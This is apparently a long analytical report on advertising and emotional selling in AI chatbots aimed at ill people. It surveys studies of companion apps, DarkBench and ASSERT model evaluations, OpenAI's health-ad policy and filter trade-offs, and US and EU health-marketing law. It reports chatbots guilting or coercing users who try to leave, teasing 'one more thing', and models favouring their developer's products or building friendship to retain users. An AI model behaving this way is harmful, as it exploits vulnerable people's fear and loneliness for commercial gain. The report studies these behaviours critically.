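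Five of the apps answered with emotional manipulation 37.4 percent of the time, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed to need her. Others played on the fear of missing out by hinting at something she would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, did none of this in 200 conversations. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and at the time it carried no ads and sold no premium extras. One app can't prove that the business model made the difference, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

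The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, send a goodbye and receive one of six replies. Participants were then free to end the conversation.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
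| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. Promising one more thing worked by making people curious, while anger accounted for many of the extra messages after the other manipulative replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. De Freitas and colleagues had not expected guilt to matter, because 15 minutes is too short to form much of a bond. A patient who has talked to the same assistant through months of chemotherapy may feel guilty.

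The message counts overstate how persuasive the manipulative replies were. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after such a reply, and in about three-quarters of them people repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, and some offered to come back later. Jessie also had nothing to sell, so the experiment measured attention rather than purchases, though an extra minute of conversation is long enough for an assistant to make another offer.

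The tactic that worked best, hinting at new information as the user leaves, would be especially hard to resist in medicine. If an assistant writes, "Before you go, there's something you should know about your arm," a patient can't sensibly ignore it, because it might be a warning about infection, even though it might also be a pitch for skin cream.

In a final experiment, the manipulative replies also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive language had the strongest effect. As with the mild designs in the identity protection experiment, a company concerned about its reputation would probably choose the gentler methods, which are also the ones a patient is least likely to recognise.

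### Tests of the models themselves

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure dark patterns in language models tested outside any app. It used 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products and befriending users to retain them. Other language models judged the replies of 14 models, all now outdated. On average, 48 percent of replies contained the behaviour being tested, ranging from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. For friendship-building, the average was 77 percent.

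These percentages do not describe everyday use, because the prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour. The benchmark also does not test selling, and it includes no sponsor or instructions from an operator. Kran and colleagues suggest that models built to push subscriptions might shame users who decline, as some websites do, but they left that for others to test.

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for deception, though not for emotional selling. It used 120 simulated conversations each for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. Its main finding is that deception is hard to measure. The table shows how often each model passed under each judge model.

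| Judge | Pass rate of GPT-5.5 | Pass rate of Opus 4.7 | Pass rate of Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when it is the judge, and Opus 4.7 ranks first under the other two judges. Judges with similar totals often flagged different conversations. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 nearly the same score, but their verdicts differed on 26 of its 120 conversations.

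Kran and colleagues used three judges, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Emotional selling is probably harder to score than deception. A judge can check a claim against the facts, but whether "I'm sorry this is so frightening" is comfort or pressure depends on what comes next and who profits from it.

### Weight-loss advertising after an eating disorder

Research on people with medical histories mostly concerns ordinary online ads. Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022), in *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, interviewed 21 people with histories of disordered eating, dieting or body stigma. Participants said weight-loss ads reinforced their low self-esteem and deepened their anxiety about food and exercise.

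One woman described a quiz that asked when she had last been at her ideal weight. She never had been, and the question made her ashamed. The quiz then produced a personal plan, and she thinks an ad like this led her to start intermittent fasting. The quiz followed nearly the same three steps as the sleeve conversation, but with multiple-choice answers instead of a chat, where an assistant could ask better follow-up questions than any quiz.

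Several participants believed that advertisers were using searches they had made while ill. A 25-year-old felt that ads were still aimed at the person she had been at 15. Others practised intuitive eating, an approach to recovery that rejects dieting, and said that reading about it brought them more diet ads. These are the participants' explanations, since the researchers did not examine the advertising systems. The one about intuitive eating is plausible because a page about giving up diets contains many of the same words as a page about starting one. Software that matches ads to a chat by topic could likewise show diet ads to someone discussing how to give up dieting.

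Gak and colleagues recruited mainly from online communities that were already critical of diet culture, so the interviews show how the harm can happen but not how often. The eating disorder charity Beat found similar complaints in *Online advertising and eating disorders*, its 2021 survey of 182 people. Almost all had seen ads that could be harmful to them, 80 percent saw such ads at least daily, and 64 percent felt personally targeted. People who were upset by advertising may have been more likely to answer. Even so, many said it was too simple to say that ads had caused their illness, and said instead that ads kept it going or made recovery harder. One respondent's eating disorder "spiraled" after she bought diet pills from a pop-up ad.

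A click does not show that content is welcome. *Impact Ambivalence* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) examined why people with eating disorders look at food content online, through an exploratory study of 23 people and a deeper study of 22. Participants sought out the content both to help their recovery and because of the disorder. Many gave it up when they noticed the harm, then returned in hope of the benefits. An assistant that learns from engagement would treat those returns as customer loyalty.

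### Hope in cancer advertising

Alternative cancer clinics rely more on hope than on shame. In *Advertising Alternative Cancer Treatments and Approaches on Meta Social Media Platforms*, Zenone, Snyder and colleagues (2023) looked for ads by 86 such clinics on Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other services during one week in December 2021. They found 310 relevant ads from 11 clinics.

About two-thirds of the ads addressed people with few options left, often by suggesting that their doctors had given up too early. More than half used patients' stories, including several from people who said the clinic had cured them. A quarter stated directly that the treatment could cure cancer or prolong life. Another quarter emphasised affection. One clinic promised that "you are not a chart or diagnosis", and another described a doctor hugging a crying patient.

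A good hospital might also say much of this about itself, and patients do want doctors who care about them. It becomes exploitative because the clinics use it to sell scientifically unsupported treatments to people whose need for hope makes them less likely to ask for evidence. Zenone and colleagues point out that patients who use alternative treatments also face a higher risk of death than those who have conventional treatment.

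One clinic in Arizona placed 146 of the 310 ads, so the percentages depend heavily on its advertising. The study also did not measure whether anyone booked treatment after seeing an ad. Its findings show which appeals these clinics make, which helps in recognising the same appeals in a chatbot's answer, but they do not show how well those appeals work.

Businesses with unproven treatments reach patients by buying ads on Google searches such as "stage 4 cancer treatment", according to *The Public Health Perils of Search Engine Marketing*. A search like that reveals a diagnosis, but a conversation with an AI assistant can also reveal that the patient has two young children, no longer trusts her oncologist and has some savings.

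### What researchers have yet to combine

Each of these studies measured part of the problem, but none observed a deployed shopping assistant selling to patients. De Freitas and colleagues tested emotional pressure that kept people talking, but did not measure whether it led them to buy anything. Wu and colleagues' flight experiments tested sponsored recommendations that did not exploit illness or fear. Gak and Zenone's teams studied sellers' messages to people with medical histories, but in ads that could not reply.

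Research on cancer marketing has been moving into new settings. *Targeting Cancer Patients with Treatment Disinformation Online* (Zenone, 2026) draws on studies of Google and Meta ads, crowdfunding campaigns, books on Amazon, and clinics' listings and reviews. None of these settings is a chatbot. Wójcik and colleagues included health chatbots in their literature search, but they were looking for commercial steering in general and could have missed work on emotional appeals.

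A direct measurement would need access to real conversations, some way of knowing which users were ill, and records of what they bought and returned. Operators have the conversations and often the purchase and return records. A cheaper experiment could give simulated patients the same symptoms and budget but different levels of fear, then compare the products that the assistant offers. If the frightened patients were offered more expensive products or more subscriptions, that would be good evidence that the assistant was using their fear to sell, although it wouldn't show how real patients respond.

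### When emotional language helps

A serious argument against keeping emotion out of these conversations is that many patients come to an assistant partly for comfort, and it can help them. An assistant that answered a frightened woman with only a list of sleeve sizes could not be accused of manipulation, but it would not be much use to her. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI companions reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Kran and colleagues mention research in which humanlike chatbots gave comfort and reduced suicidal thoughts, though they also warn that users may come to rely on a chatbot instead of a professional.

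Public health campaigns also deliberately use fear, guilt and hope. Governments put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, and screening programmes remind people what a missed tumour could mean. Few people call this exploitation, and an unemotional warning might save fewer lives.

But the health agency, unlike a seller, usually earns nothing when someone stops smoking, and stopping really does reduce the danger shown in the picture. Everyone sees the same picture, so critics can object to it. An assistant's private reply to a patient gets no such scrutiny, and the assistant's operator may earn a commission if fear leads the patient to buy.

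An emotional appeal to an ill person can be acceptable even when the seller profits from it. A pharmacy's assistant might tell an older man with lung disease that flu could put him in hospital, and offer to book his vaccination. The pharmacy makes money and the message may frighten him, but a nurse with nothing to gain would tell him the same.

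## Keeping advertising out of health conversations

An operator can avoid showing ads to people who are discussing an illness by using software that detects sensitive conversations and withholds ads from them. This is the main safeguard in ChatGPT. It covers only the separate advertising slot, so it would not remove a sponsor from a system prompt, an affiliate link from a shopping tool's results or a clinic's web page from an answer's sources.

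### How OpenAI's rule changed

When OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026, it promised that none would appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It also turned away health companies as advertisers, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. The changelog in OpenAI's ad policies shows that it has since loosened both restrictions.

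| 2026 | Where ads may appear | Who may advertise |
|---|---|---|
| February | Not near health topics | No health companies |
| April | OpenAI stops blocking medical advice by default, but still blocks sensitive conversations | No change listed |
| July | No change listed | OpenAI clarifies which health categories and countries are eligible |
| November | OpenAI describes the protected situations in more detail | Nine health categories in the US, case by case |

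The April change was partly reasonable. Someone who asks how much protein a runner needs is asking about health, but hardly needs protection from a shoe ad. The change also made the rule harder to apply. Software can recognise a medical topic fairly easily, but it now has to determine whether the subject is sensitive for the person asking.

OpenAI revised the policy seven times between March and November, but never corrected the launch post. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out the mismatch between the two in August. A patient who reads the original announcement could still believe that ads never appear near any health topic.

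### Who may advertise and where

A company needs OpenAI's approval to advertise medical products or services, and even then it cannot advertise everywhere. In the US, OpenAI can approve ads for disease awareness campaigns, minimally invasive cosmetic procedures, consumer medical devices and apps, dietary supplements, dental services, vision products, health insurance, hospitals and urgent care, and medical tests. Outside the US, it generally prohibits healthcare advertising.

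The seller of the 90-dollar compression sleeve would probably need approval, because the sleeve is a medical device, but the seller of the skin cream might not need it if the ad made no medical claims. Neither ad should appear in a conversation about the woman's lymphoedema, but either could appear when she asks about something else.

Hospitals are already advertising under the new rules. Pennic (2026), in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*, reports that the marketing company WebMD Ignite has started a cardiology campaign for a leading academic medical centre. OpenAI decides whether each advertiser qualifies and where its ads appear, and bars ads from sensitive personal health discussions. The centre's ads should therefore not reach a man who has just described his chest pain, but they might reach someone asking about heart-healthy cooking, possibly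 because of a recent heart attack.

OpenAI also restricts the ads themselves, banning unsupported treatment claims, experimental therapies, diet pills and health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions". These rules still apply when the filter misses a sensitive conversation, but even a truthful supplement ad could harm someone with kidney disease.

### What the policy protects

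The policy of 20 November excludes ads from several kinds of personal conversation:

- A sensitive health condition of the user, a family member or a close friend, or significant mental distress in a specific person.
- Grief, loneliness, coercion, serious illness, serious financial hardship and other forms of personal vulnerability.
- Unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, such as an exclusive attachment or the replacement of human support.

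OpenAI separately excludes ads from conversations about a suicide or self-harm crisis. The list of exclusions is not exhaustive, and much depends on OpenAI's judgement of what the conversation is about, whether that subject is central, and whether the user discloses a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference does not necessarily rule out an ad. Presenting a question as fiction or education also does not automatically make an ad acceptable, so a patient who writes "my character has just found a lump" may still be protected from ads.

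OpenAI does not define a "sensitive" health condition. Cancer must qualify and a blister presumably doesn't, but arthritis, eczema and mild asthma are less clear. Still, a fixed list of words would work badly, because software that looked for "cancer" would block ads in conversations about horoscopes and miss a cancer patient who writes only that her arm has been swollen since her operation.

People often mention their health to ChatGPT while discussing something else. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used a classifier, software that sorts text into categories, on 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found explicit personal health information in 21.3 percent of them, most often as background. The definition was broad, and one in five conversations probably doesn't need to be free of ads. But OpenAI's filter constantly has to classify conversations like these.

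### The filter's two kinds of error

This kind of filter typically scores each conversation on how likely it is to be sensitive and withholds ads when the score is above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is too high, patients see ads they should not, and if it is too low, the operator loses advertising space in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's policy includes no error rate for either mistake.

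Suppose an assistant has 10 million health conversations and 100 million ordinary shopping conversations a week. A filter that catches 99 percent of the health conversations still leaves 100,000 of them open to advertising. If it also wrongly blocks 1 percent of the shopping conversations, the operator loses a million chances to advertise.

A missed conversation will carry an ad only if the system also has a suitable advertiser, but patients who use the assistant frequently have more chances to see one. If the filter missed 1 percent of health conversations at random, someone who had 50 a year would have a 39 percent chance of at least one miss (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The errors probably aren't random, though. A filter may repeatedly miss conversations with people who write in slang, use a less common language or don't name their illness, and those people would then see more than their share of the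 ads.

The operator could raise the threshold to recover some of the lost advertising space. The effect might look like this:

| Weekly result | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations open to ads | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Shopping conversations wrongly blocked | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Extra places for ads | – | 700,000 |

Early advertisers in ChatGPT paid about 60 dollars per thousand views, according to AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were but it was wrong*. At that price, with one ad in every open conversation, the looser filter would earn the operator an extra 42,000 dollars a week. Of this, 12,000 dollars would come from the 200,000 additional health conversations in which the filter fails to protect patients, and the rest from shoppers it no longer blocks.

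Charging by the click would bring in a similar amount. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reports that people clicked on her software company's ads 1.3 percent of the time. At the 3 to 5 dollars a click that OpenAI suggests, a thousand views would bring in 39 to 65 dollars.

### Pressure on the threshold

In this example, the looser filter adds less than 1 percent to the operator's advertising income. A large company could easily afford the stricter filter. But the average price probably understates what borderline conversations are worth, since clinics can afford to bid far more than most shops.

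OpenAI also needs the advertising revenue. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) cites internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. In January the company expected "low billions" of dollars from advertising this year, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August, advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year at its current rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

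In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or let the system optimise for results such as sales. A system that targets likely buyers may well detect that people who have just left hospital buy certain products. Its operator would then have a commercial reason to show them ads for those products wherever the filter allowed it.

A company is also more likely to notice when its filter blocks too many ads than when it lets one into a health conversation. Advertisers can complain that their campaigns get too few views, and staff can measure the lost income. A patient who sees an ad below her question can report it, but she doesn't know that the filter has failed and may see nothing wrong with the ad.

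Advertisers and OpenAI also have some commercial reasons to keep ads out of health conversations. Few brands want a cheerful ad below a conversation about a dying parent, and AdExchanger quotes Phillip Thune of the advertising software company Adthena as saying that early advertisers on ChatGPT got "no assurances" about placement. For OpenAI, the loss of trust from a scandal could outweigh the ad revenue. These incentives help most in obviously distressing conversations and less when someone is calmly comparing supplements after a transplant, because the advertiser may welcome that placement.

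The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asked whether voluntary safeguards would last once advertising became central to the business. So far, OpenAI has kept its ban on ads in personal health conversations but has narrowed the ad-free area around them.

### Ads near health questions in practice

Deda's company, SE Ranking, ran about 2,500 commercial healthcare prompts through ChatGPT in July and found that 28.7 percent of the answers had ads below them. The rate in Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, was 2.6 percent. SE Ranking sells software for tracking such ads.

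Search Engine Journal warns that the ChatGPT figure does not prove the filter failed. The prompts, which SE Ranking did not publish, were commercial searches it had classed as healthcare, not accounts of personal illness. OpenAI's rules may have allowed all of those ads.

The comparison with Google is informative even though the two samples were collected more than three weeks apart. AI Mode showed ads on 29 percent of commercial prompts overall, slightly more than ChatGPT, but very few of those ads appeared near healthcare. Stricter rules may explain this, or Google may have had fewer health advertisers in AI Mode.

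Other commercial data suggests that ChatGPT also limits ads on some topics. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* found less than half as many ads on topics related to pharmaceutical products as on topics such as cars and hotels. Neither dataset can show how often the filter misses a real patient. Measuring that would require a test designed for it.

### Wigs, memories and carers

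Suppose a woman asks where to buy a natural-looking wig. Her question doesn't reveal an illness, and an ad for wigs might be useful. If she adds that she lost her hair during chemotherapy and wants to look like herself at her daughter's wedding, she has disclosed a sensitive condition. The filter then has to classify the cancer as either central or a passing detail in a question about wigs.

Withholding the ad seems right here because she loses little by not seeing it, since ChatGPT can still recommend wigs in its answer. Wrongly showing an ad could put a "miracle" hair serum or a cosmetic clinic in front of someone who is unhappy about her appearance. OpenAI's content rules should block the serum ad if its claims are false, but they may allow the clinic's ad.

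It can also be hard to tell whether a request for a gift is a health conversation. The policy against ads in health conversations applies when a user asks what to bring a close friend who starts chemotherapy on Monday, because it covers the friend's condition. But suppose a user who has been clear of cancer for ten years wants a birthday present for the nurse who treated her. Her illness explains the gift but has little to do with what she needs now, and an ad for flowers would do no obvious harm. Blocking ads whenever a survivor mentions her past illness would treat her as a patient for the rest of her life.

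Health details from earlier chats are harder to keep out of advertising. Suppose the woman with lymphoedema told ChatGPT about her swollen arm last week, and today she asks what to pack for a beach holiday. If she has personalisation switched on, last week's chat may influence which ads she sees today. The placement rule refers to "the content and context of a conversation", but OpenAI does not explain whether that includes ChatGPT's memories of her, or whether it removes health details from those memories before using them to choose ads. She could therefore see an ad for skin cream because of her illness, even if the filter finds no illness in today's conversation.

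She can avoid this by turning off the use of past chats and memory for ads. In the European Union, OpenAI's privacy policy allows earlier chats to shape ads only with the user's consent (Cornelißen, 2026, *ChatGPT-Werbung*). Generic ads there still use the current chat, location, time of day and device type.

Carers may never mention an illness. A man who asks for finger food for somebody who won't sit through a meal, then for an alarm that sounds when the front door opens at night, may be looking after a wife with dementia. Each request on its own looks like ordinary shopping, so the filter would have to combine the two to detect that he is probably exhausted and frightened.

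The policy clearly covers his wife's condition if he describes it, because she is a family member. That rule may not cover a paid care worker's client, but the separate rule on personal vulnerability refers to any "real person" with a serious health condition. Microsoft's Copilot study found that people often ask about somebody else's symptoms, so a filter that looked only for "I" and "my" would miss many carers.

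### Detecting vulnerability creates sensitive data

Software has to classify someone as ill before it can withhold an ad from her for that reason. That classification is sensitive information, even if she never said she was ill and even if it is wrong.

An operator can limit the risk by judging each conversation separately, passing only "ad" or "no ad" to the advertising system, and deleting the result. But then the filter cannot protect the woman packing for her holiday. A lasting mark on her account could protect her next week, but it would add her to a list of ill people, which a hacker could steal or new management could use for marketing.

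Such a list could include some 80 million people. Gross and van Kolfschooten's *Advertising to the distressed* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million and the share who use it for emotional support at about 10 percent. OpenAI already makes one lasting inference of this kind when it predicts which users are under 18, partly from the general topics they discuss. The same method could be used to estimate who is ill.

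Some chatbots already handle health information carelessly. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested what chatbots send to other companies, using prompts such as "pregnancy test near me". Three chatbots sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records how people use a website. Fifteen shared conversation links or identifiers with outside advertising, analytics or social media services. The Capitol Forum's *DeepAI Chatbot Displaying Unauthorized Amazon Ads* (2026) reports that another chatbot, DeepAI, targeted ads using health details from people's prompts.

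These failures show why an operator should run its filter before it contacts any outside advertising company, though they do not show that OpenAI misuses its filter's results. If the operator asks an exchange for an ad before checking the conversation, the exchange may already have learned something about the patient by the time the filter runs.

### Other ways to avoid ads

An operator that carries no advertising doesn't need a filter to keep ads out of health conversations. AiNews' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reported in February that Anthropic has said its assistant Claude will stay free of ads. Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, written for an advertising industry body, describes how OpenAI's biggest competitors presented themselves as ad-free and ran Super Bowl commercials attacking ads in chatbots. The promise is also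 good marketing for Anthropic, but that doesn't make it less useful to patients.

An ad-free app protects people only from ads in that app. Another company can build a shop's assistant on a Claude model and instruct it to favour sponsors, as Wu and colleagues did in their experiments. Claude can also cite a seller's web page, although in the stem cell study it did so less than most other chatbots.

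OpenAI's main alternative to seeing ads is to pay for Plus or Pro. Free users can also turn ads off, according to OpenAI's help page, but they get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation and deep research. A patient might want deep research for reading about a treatment. The Go plan doesn't let users turn ads off. Temporary Chats have no ads on any plan, so a free user can ask a private question there. But these chats don't use memory, so she must explain her medical history again each time.

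A separate health product makes health conversations easier to detect, because the operator can exclude ads from everything inside it. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records* (2026) describes the space that OpenAI announced in July. Neither OpenAI's ad policy nor its help page has a specific rule for this space, so the general exclusion for personal health has to cover it. Many people will still ask health questions in ordinary chats, especially when they don't yet know that the question is medical. A separate health product owned by a seller, such as Amazon Health AI, can also lead to a purchase without showing ads.

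Meta uses conversations with its AI tools to target ads on its social media platforms, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that Meta has said it won't use conversations about health for this, but that it is unclear how Meta will separate them from other conversations. If Meta used a health conversation by mistake, the patient would find it harder to notice than a similar mistake in ChatGPT, because the ad could appear days later among her friends' photos.

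### Paying for free access

The best argument for advertising is that it lets people use a good assistant without paying. OpenAI says ads help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. For a patient who can't afford a doctor, a free assistant with an ad below the answer may be much better than no assistant.

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, examine this argument with a mathematical model. One company chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of its plans. Each user has a value θ between 0 and 1, which measures how much better service is worth to them. A company that sells only subscriptions considers the "virtual value" of serving each user:

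v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of users whose value is θ or lower, and f(θ) measures how common that value is. The term after the minus sign is the income the company would lose because improving a cheap plan makes its expensive plans harder to sell. If users are spread evenly between 0 and 1, v(θ) equals 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below 0.5, so the company offers them no useful service. Advertising income can make it profitable to serve some of them.

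In the model, some users whose plans carry full advertising are better off, while users with partly ad-supported or ad-free plans are worse off. Ads make the partly ad-supported plans worse, so the company can charge more for the ad-free ones without improving them. Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate limit on advertising can benefit users more than either a ban or no limit, because the company keeps some of the income while the ads do less harm to the service.

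The subscription-only case is more extreme than reality, since ChatGPT had a free plan for years before it had ads. The model also does not include illness, but its result on limits applies well to health conversations. In the earlier example, these made up 10 million of 110 million conversations, so removing ads from them would eliminate about 9 percent of the advertising space if every conversation were worth the same. The need to fund free access justifies some advertising in ChatGPT, but it is a weak reason to put ads beside questions about chemotherapy.

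The main objection is that poorer patients carry the risk. People on the free plan depend on the filter every time they ask about their health, unlike people who can pay for Plus. Poorer users may also see more ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit that collected 3,602 ads using 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2 percent for every additional 1,000 dollars of median household income associated with an account, or by about a third over a difference of 20,000 dollars.

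The auditors could not tell what caused the pattern. It might come from advertisers' targeting or from differences in the simulated conversations. The auditors also did not measure ads near health questions. Still, if the pattern holds for real users, the patients least able to afford a bad purchase will see the most ads.

Many people seem willing to accept ads in return for free access, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. But agreeing to see a hotel ad is different from agreeing to see an ad after describing a relapse. OpenAI could give free users an ad-free mode for health questions without lowering their message limit. If anyone could switch it on without giving a diagnosis, poorer patients would no longer have to rely on the filter alone to keep ads out of their health conversations.

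## What health-marketing and consumer law requires

OpenAI can change its advertising policy at will, and did so repeatedly in 2026. The law is harder to change, and it also binds companies that have made no promises to patients. But legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for television, websites and doctors' offices, so applying them to an AI assistant takes some interpretation, and a court might disagree with the answers below about the compression sleeve.

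### Is the claim true and supported?

In the United States, the FTC polices most advertising of health products, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees prescription drug advertising and product labels. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) said that a statement, omission or sales practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they buy. The FTC presumes that significant claims about health or safety are material.

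When a seller aims a message at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. It gives the example of terminally ill people, who "might be particularly susceptible to exaggerated cure claims". By the same reasoning, it would judge a sleeve advertisement aimed at breast cancer survivors by how a reasonable survivor would understand it. She may think "peace of mind" means the cancer isn't back, even though the phrase is empty to most shoppers.

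An assistant complicates this test because it can write a message for one woman, using fears she has just described. A regulator could still treat her as a typical member of a group, such as survivors worried about recurrence. The regulator would probably need many transcripts to show that the assistant regularly misled people like her.

Before an advertisement runs, the seller must also have evidence for everything a reasonable consumer would take from it, including implied claims. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* covers supplements, equipment, apps and any other health-related product. For health benefits, the evidence generally has to come from randomised controlled trials in humans, according to Hunton's *FTC Revises Longstanding Dietary Supplement Guide to Cover All Health Products*. The guidance is not legally binding, but it explains how FTC staff interpret the law.

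One of its examples is an ointment called "Arthricure". The advertisement promises only to maintain "joint health and mobility", but it shows an elderly woman first with a walker and then dancing. FTC staff read this as a claim that the ointment dramatically improves arthritis. Similarly, if the assistant in the sleeve case offers the skin cream straight after warning that the swelling may return, many women will conclude that the cream prevents swelling, and the seller would need trials to support that claim.

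A disclaimer helps only if people notice and understand it. The FTC considers a disclosure insufficient if a significant minority of consumers still come away with the misleading claim. Online, the disclosure must be unavoidable, so a company can't put it behind a link. An assistant that makes a claim aloud should also give the disclosure aloud.

The deception test is less effective against emotional pressure. "You deserve better than the cheapest one" contains no fact that anyone could check, and the FTC generally doesn't pursue subjective claims. Omitting information that would help the buyer isn't always deceptive either. A shop need not tell customers that a rival sells an equally good sleeve for 45 dollars. But if its assistant offers to compare the available sleeves, the woman can reasonably expect to see the cheaper one, and leaving it out could mislead her.

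The FDA has recently looked harder at emotional claims in drug advertising. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Don’t Stop Me Now* (2026) reports that the agency's letters to drug companies have focused on unsupported promises about quality of life and emotional benefits. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) reports that the FDA objected in a March letter to false or misleading statements on the consumer website for Lucemyra, a drug that eases opioid withdrawal for people in recovery.

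EU law also prohibits misleading health claims. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are always illegal, including falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness. A regulator doesn't have to show that such a claim influenced anyone.

### May this product be advertised to patients?

Even a true claim may be illegal if the law bars companies from advertising the product to the public. The US and the EU differ most on prescription medicines.

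| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Compression sleeve | Legal if the claims are true and supported | Generally legal, but national rules vary |
| Dietary supplement | Legal, but sellers may not market it as a treatment for disease | Legal, but sellers may not claim that it prevents or treats disease |
| Non-prescription medicine | Legal | Generally legal, with limits on the message |
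| Prescription medicine | Legal if the advertisement also covers the risks | Illegal |

The US and New Zealand are the only developed countries that freely let companies advertise prescription drugs to the public, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. US advertisements must present a fair balance of benefits and risks. Television and radio advertisements must also state the main risks in plain language, without distracting music or images. The FDA rarely reviews an advertisement before it appears, so a misleading one can run for months before the agency objects.

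Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) explains why broadcast drug advertisements can be short. A print advertisement must summarise all the risks on the drug's approved label, but a broadcast one may give only the major risks if it tells people where to find the rest, such as on a website. This option dates from 1969, but it became practical only when the FDA explained in 1997 how companies could use it.

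The Trump administration began a crackdown on drug advertising on 9 September 2025. The US health department (HHS) complained that the number of enforcement letters had fallen from more than 130 a year in the late 1990s to three in 2023. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2026) reports that the FDA sent over 60 letters about drug advertisements at the time of the announcement, and at least nine more between January and 9 March 2026. In March the FDA also warned 30 telehealth companies about how they marketed compounded GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, according to JD Supra's *FDA pushes for broader powers to curb misleading direct to consumer drug*.

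HHS listed "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions" among the areas where the FDA would expand its oversight, but did not say what the agency would require. Public Citizen doubts that the FDA can keep up with personalised marketing. It points out that the agency's draft guidance on internet drug advertising dates from 2014, and that only seven of the 40 warning letters the FDA's drug promotion office sent between 2017 and 2023 addressed sponsored social media posts.

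The FDA also wants to require broadcast advertisements to include the full summary of risks. Latham & Watkins expected a proposed rule in December 2026. Such advertisements might become too long to be worth buying, and the firm suggests drug companies could move their spending to print and digital media. Patients might then see fewer drug advertisements on television and more beside chatbots' answers, if the chatbots' operators accept them. OpenAI's list of permitted health categories includes disease awareness campaigns but not prescription drugs.

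Public Citizen petitioned the FDA in July 2026 to ban all prescription drug advertising to the public, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*. The group argues that warning letters come too late and that even compliant advertisements persuade patients more than they inform them. It cites a 2005 experiment in which actors visited doctors with symptoms of major depression or adjustment disorder (an unusually strong reaction to stress). Doctors were significantly more likely to prescribe an antidepressant if the actor mentioned an advertised brand or asked for a medicine that might help.

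This experiment shows that patients' requests affect prescribing, but it doesn't show that the effect is always bad. Many people with major depression go untreated, and an advertisement may prompt some of them to ask for help. The results for actors portraying adjustment disorder make a stronger case for a ban, because that condition often doesn't require an antidepressant.

Zywicki (2026), in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, objects even to the FDA's more limited plan, arguing that longer lists of side effects would confuse patients and cost enough to amount to a ban. He also cites a 1976 case about pharmacies in which the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects commercial speech. A US ban on drug advertising would therefore face a serious court challenge.

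A 2001 EU directive requires member states to ban the advertising of prescription medicines to the public. A company can't avoid the ban by adding a label or a list of risks. In a 2011 case between the drug makers MSD and Merckle, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a manufacturer may put a medicine's official leaflet online, complete and unaltered, for people who look for it. If the manufacturer selects or rewrites the information for promotional reasons, it counts as advertising.

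Suppose a German patient with heart failure asks an assistant about treatments, and a drug company has paid the operator to mention dapagliflozin first. The answer would probably be illegal advertising, even if it was accurate and labelled. An American operator might be able to give the same answer legally if it included the risks and disclosed the payment.

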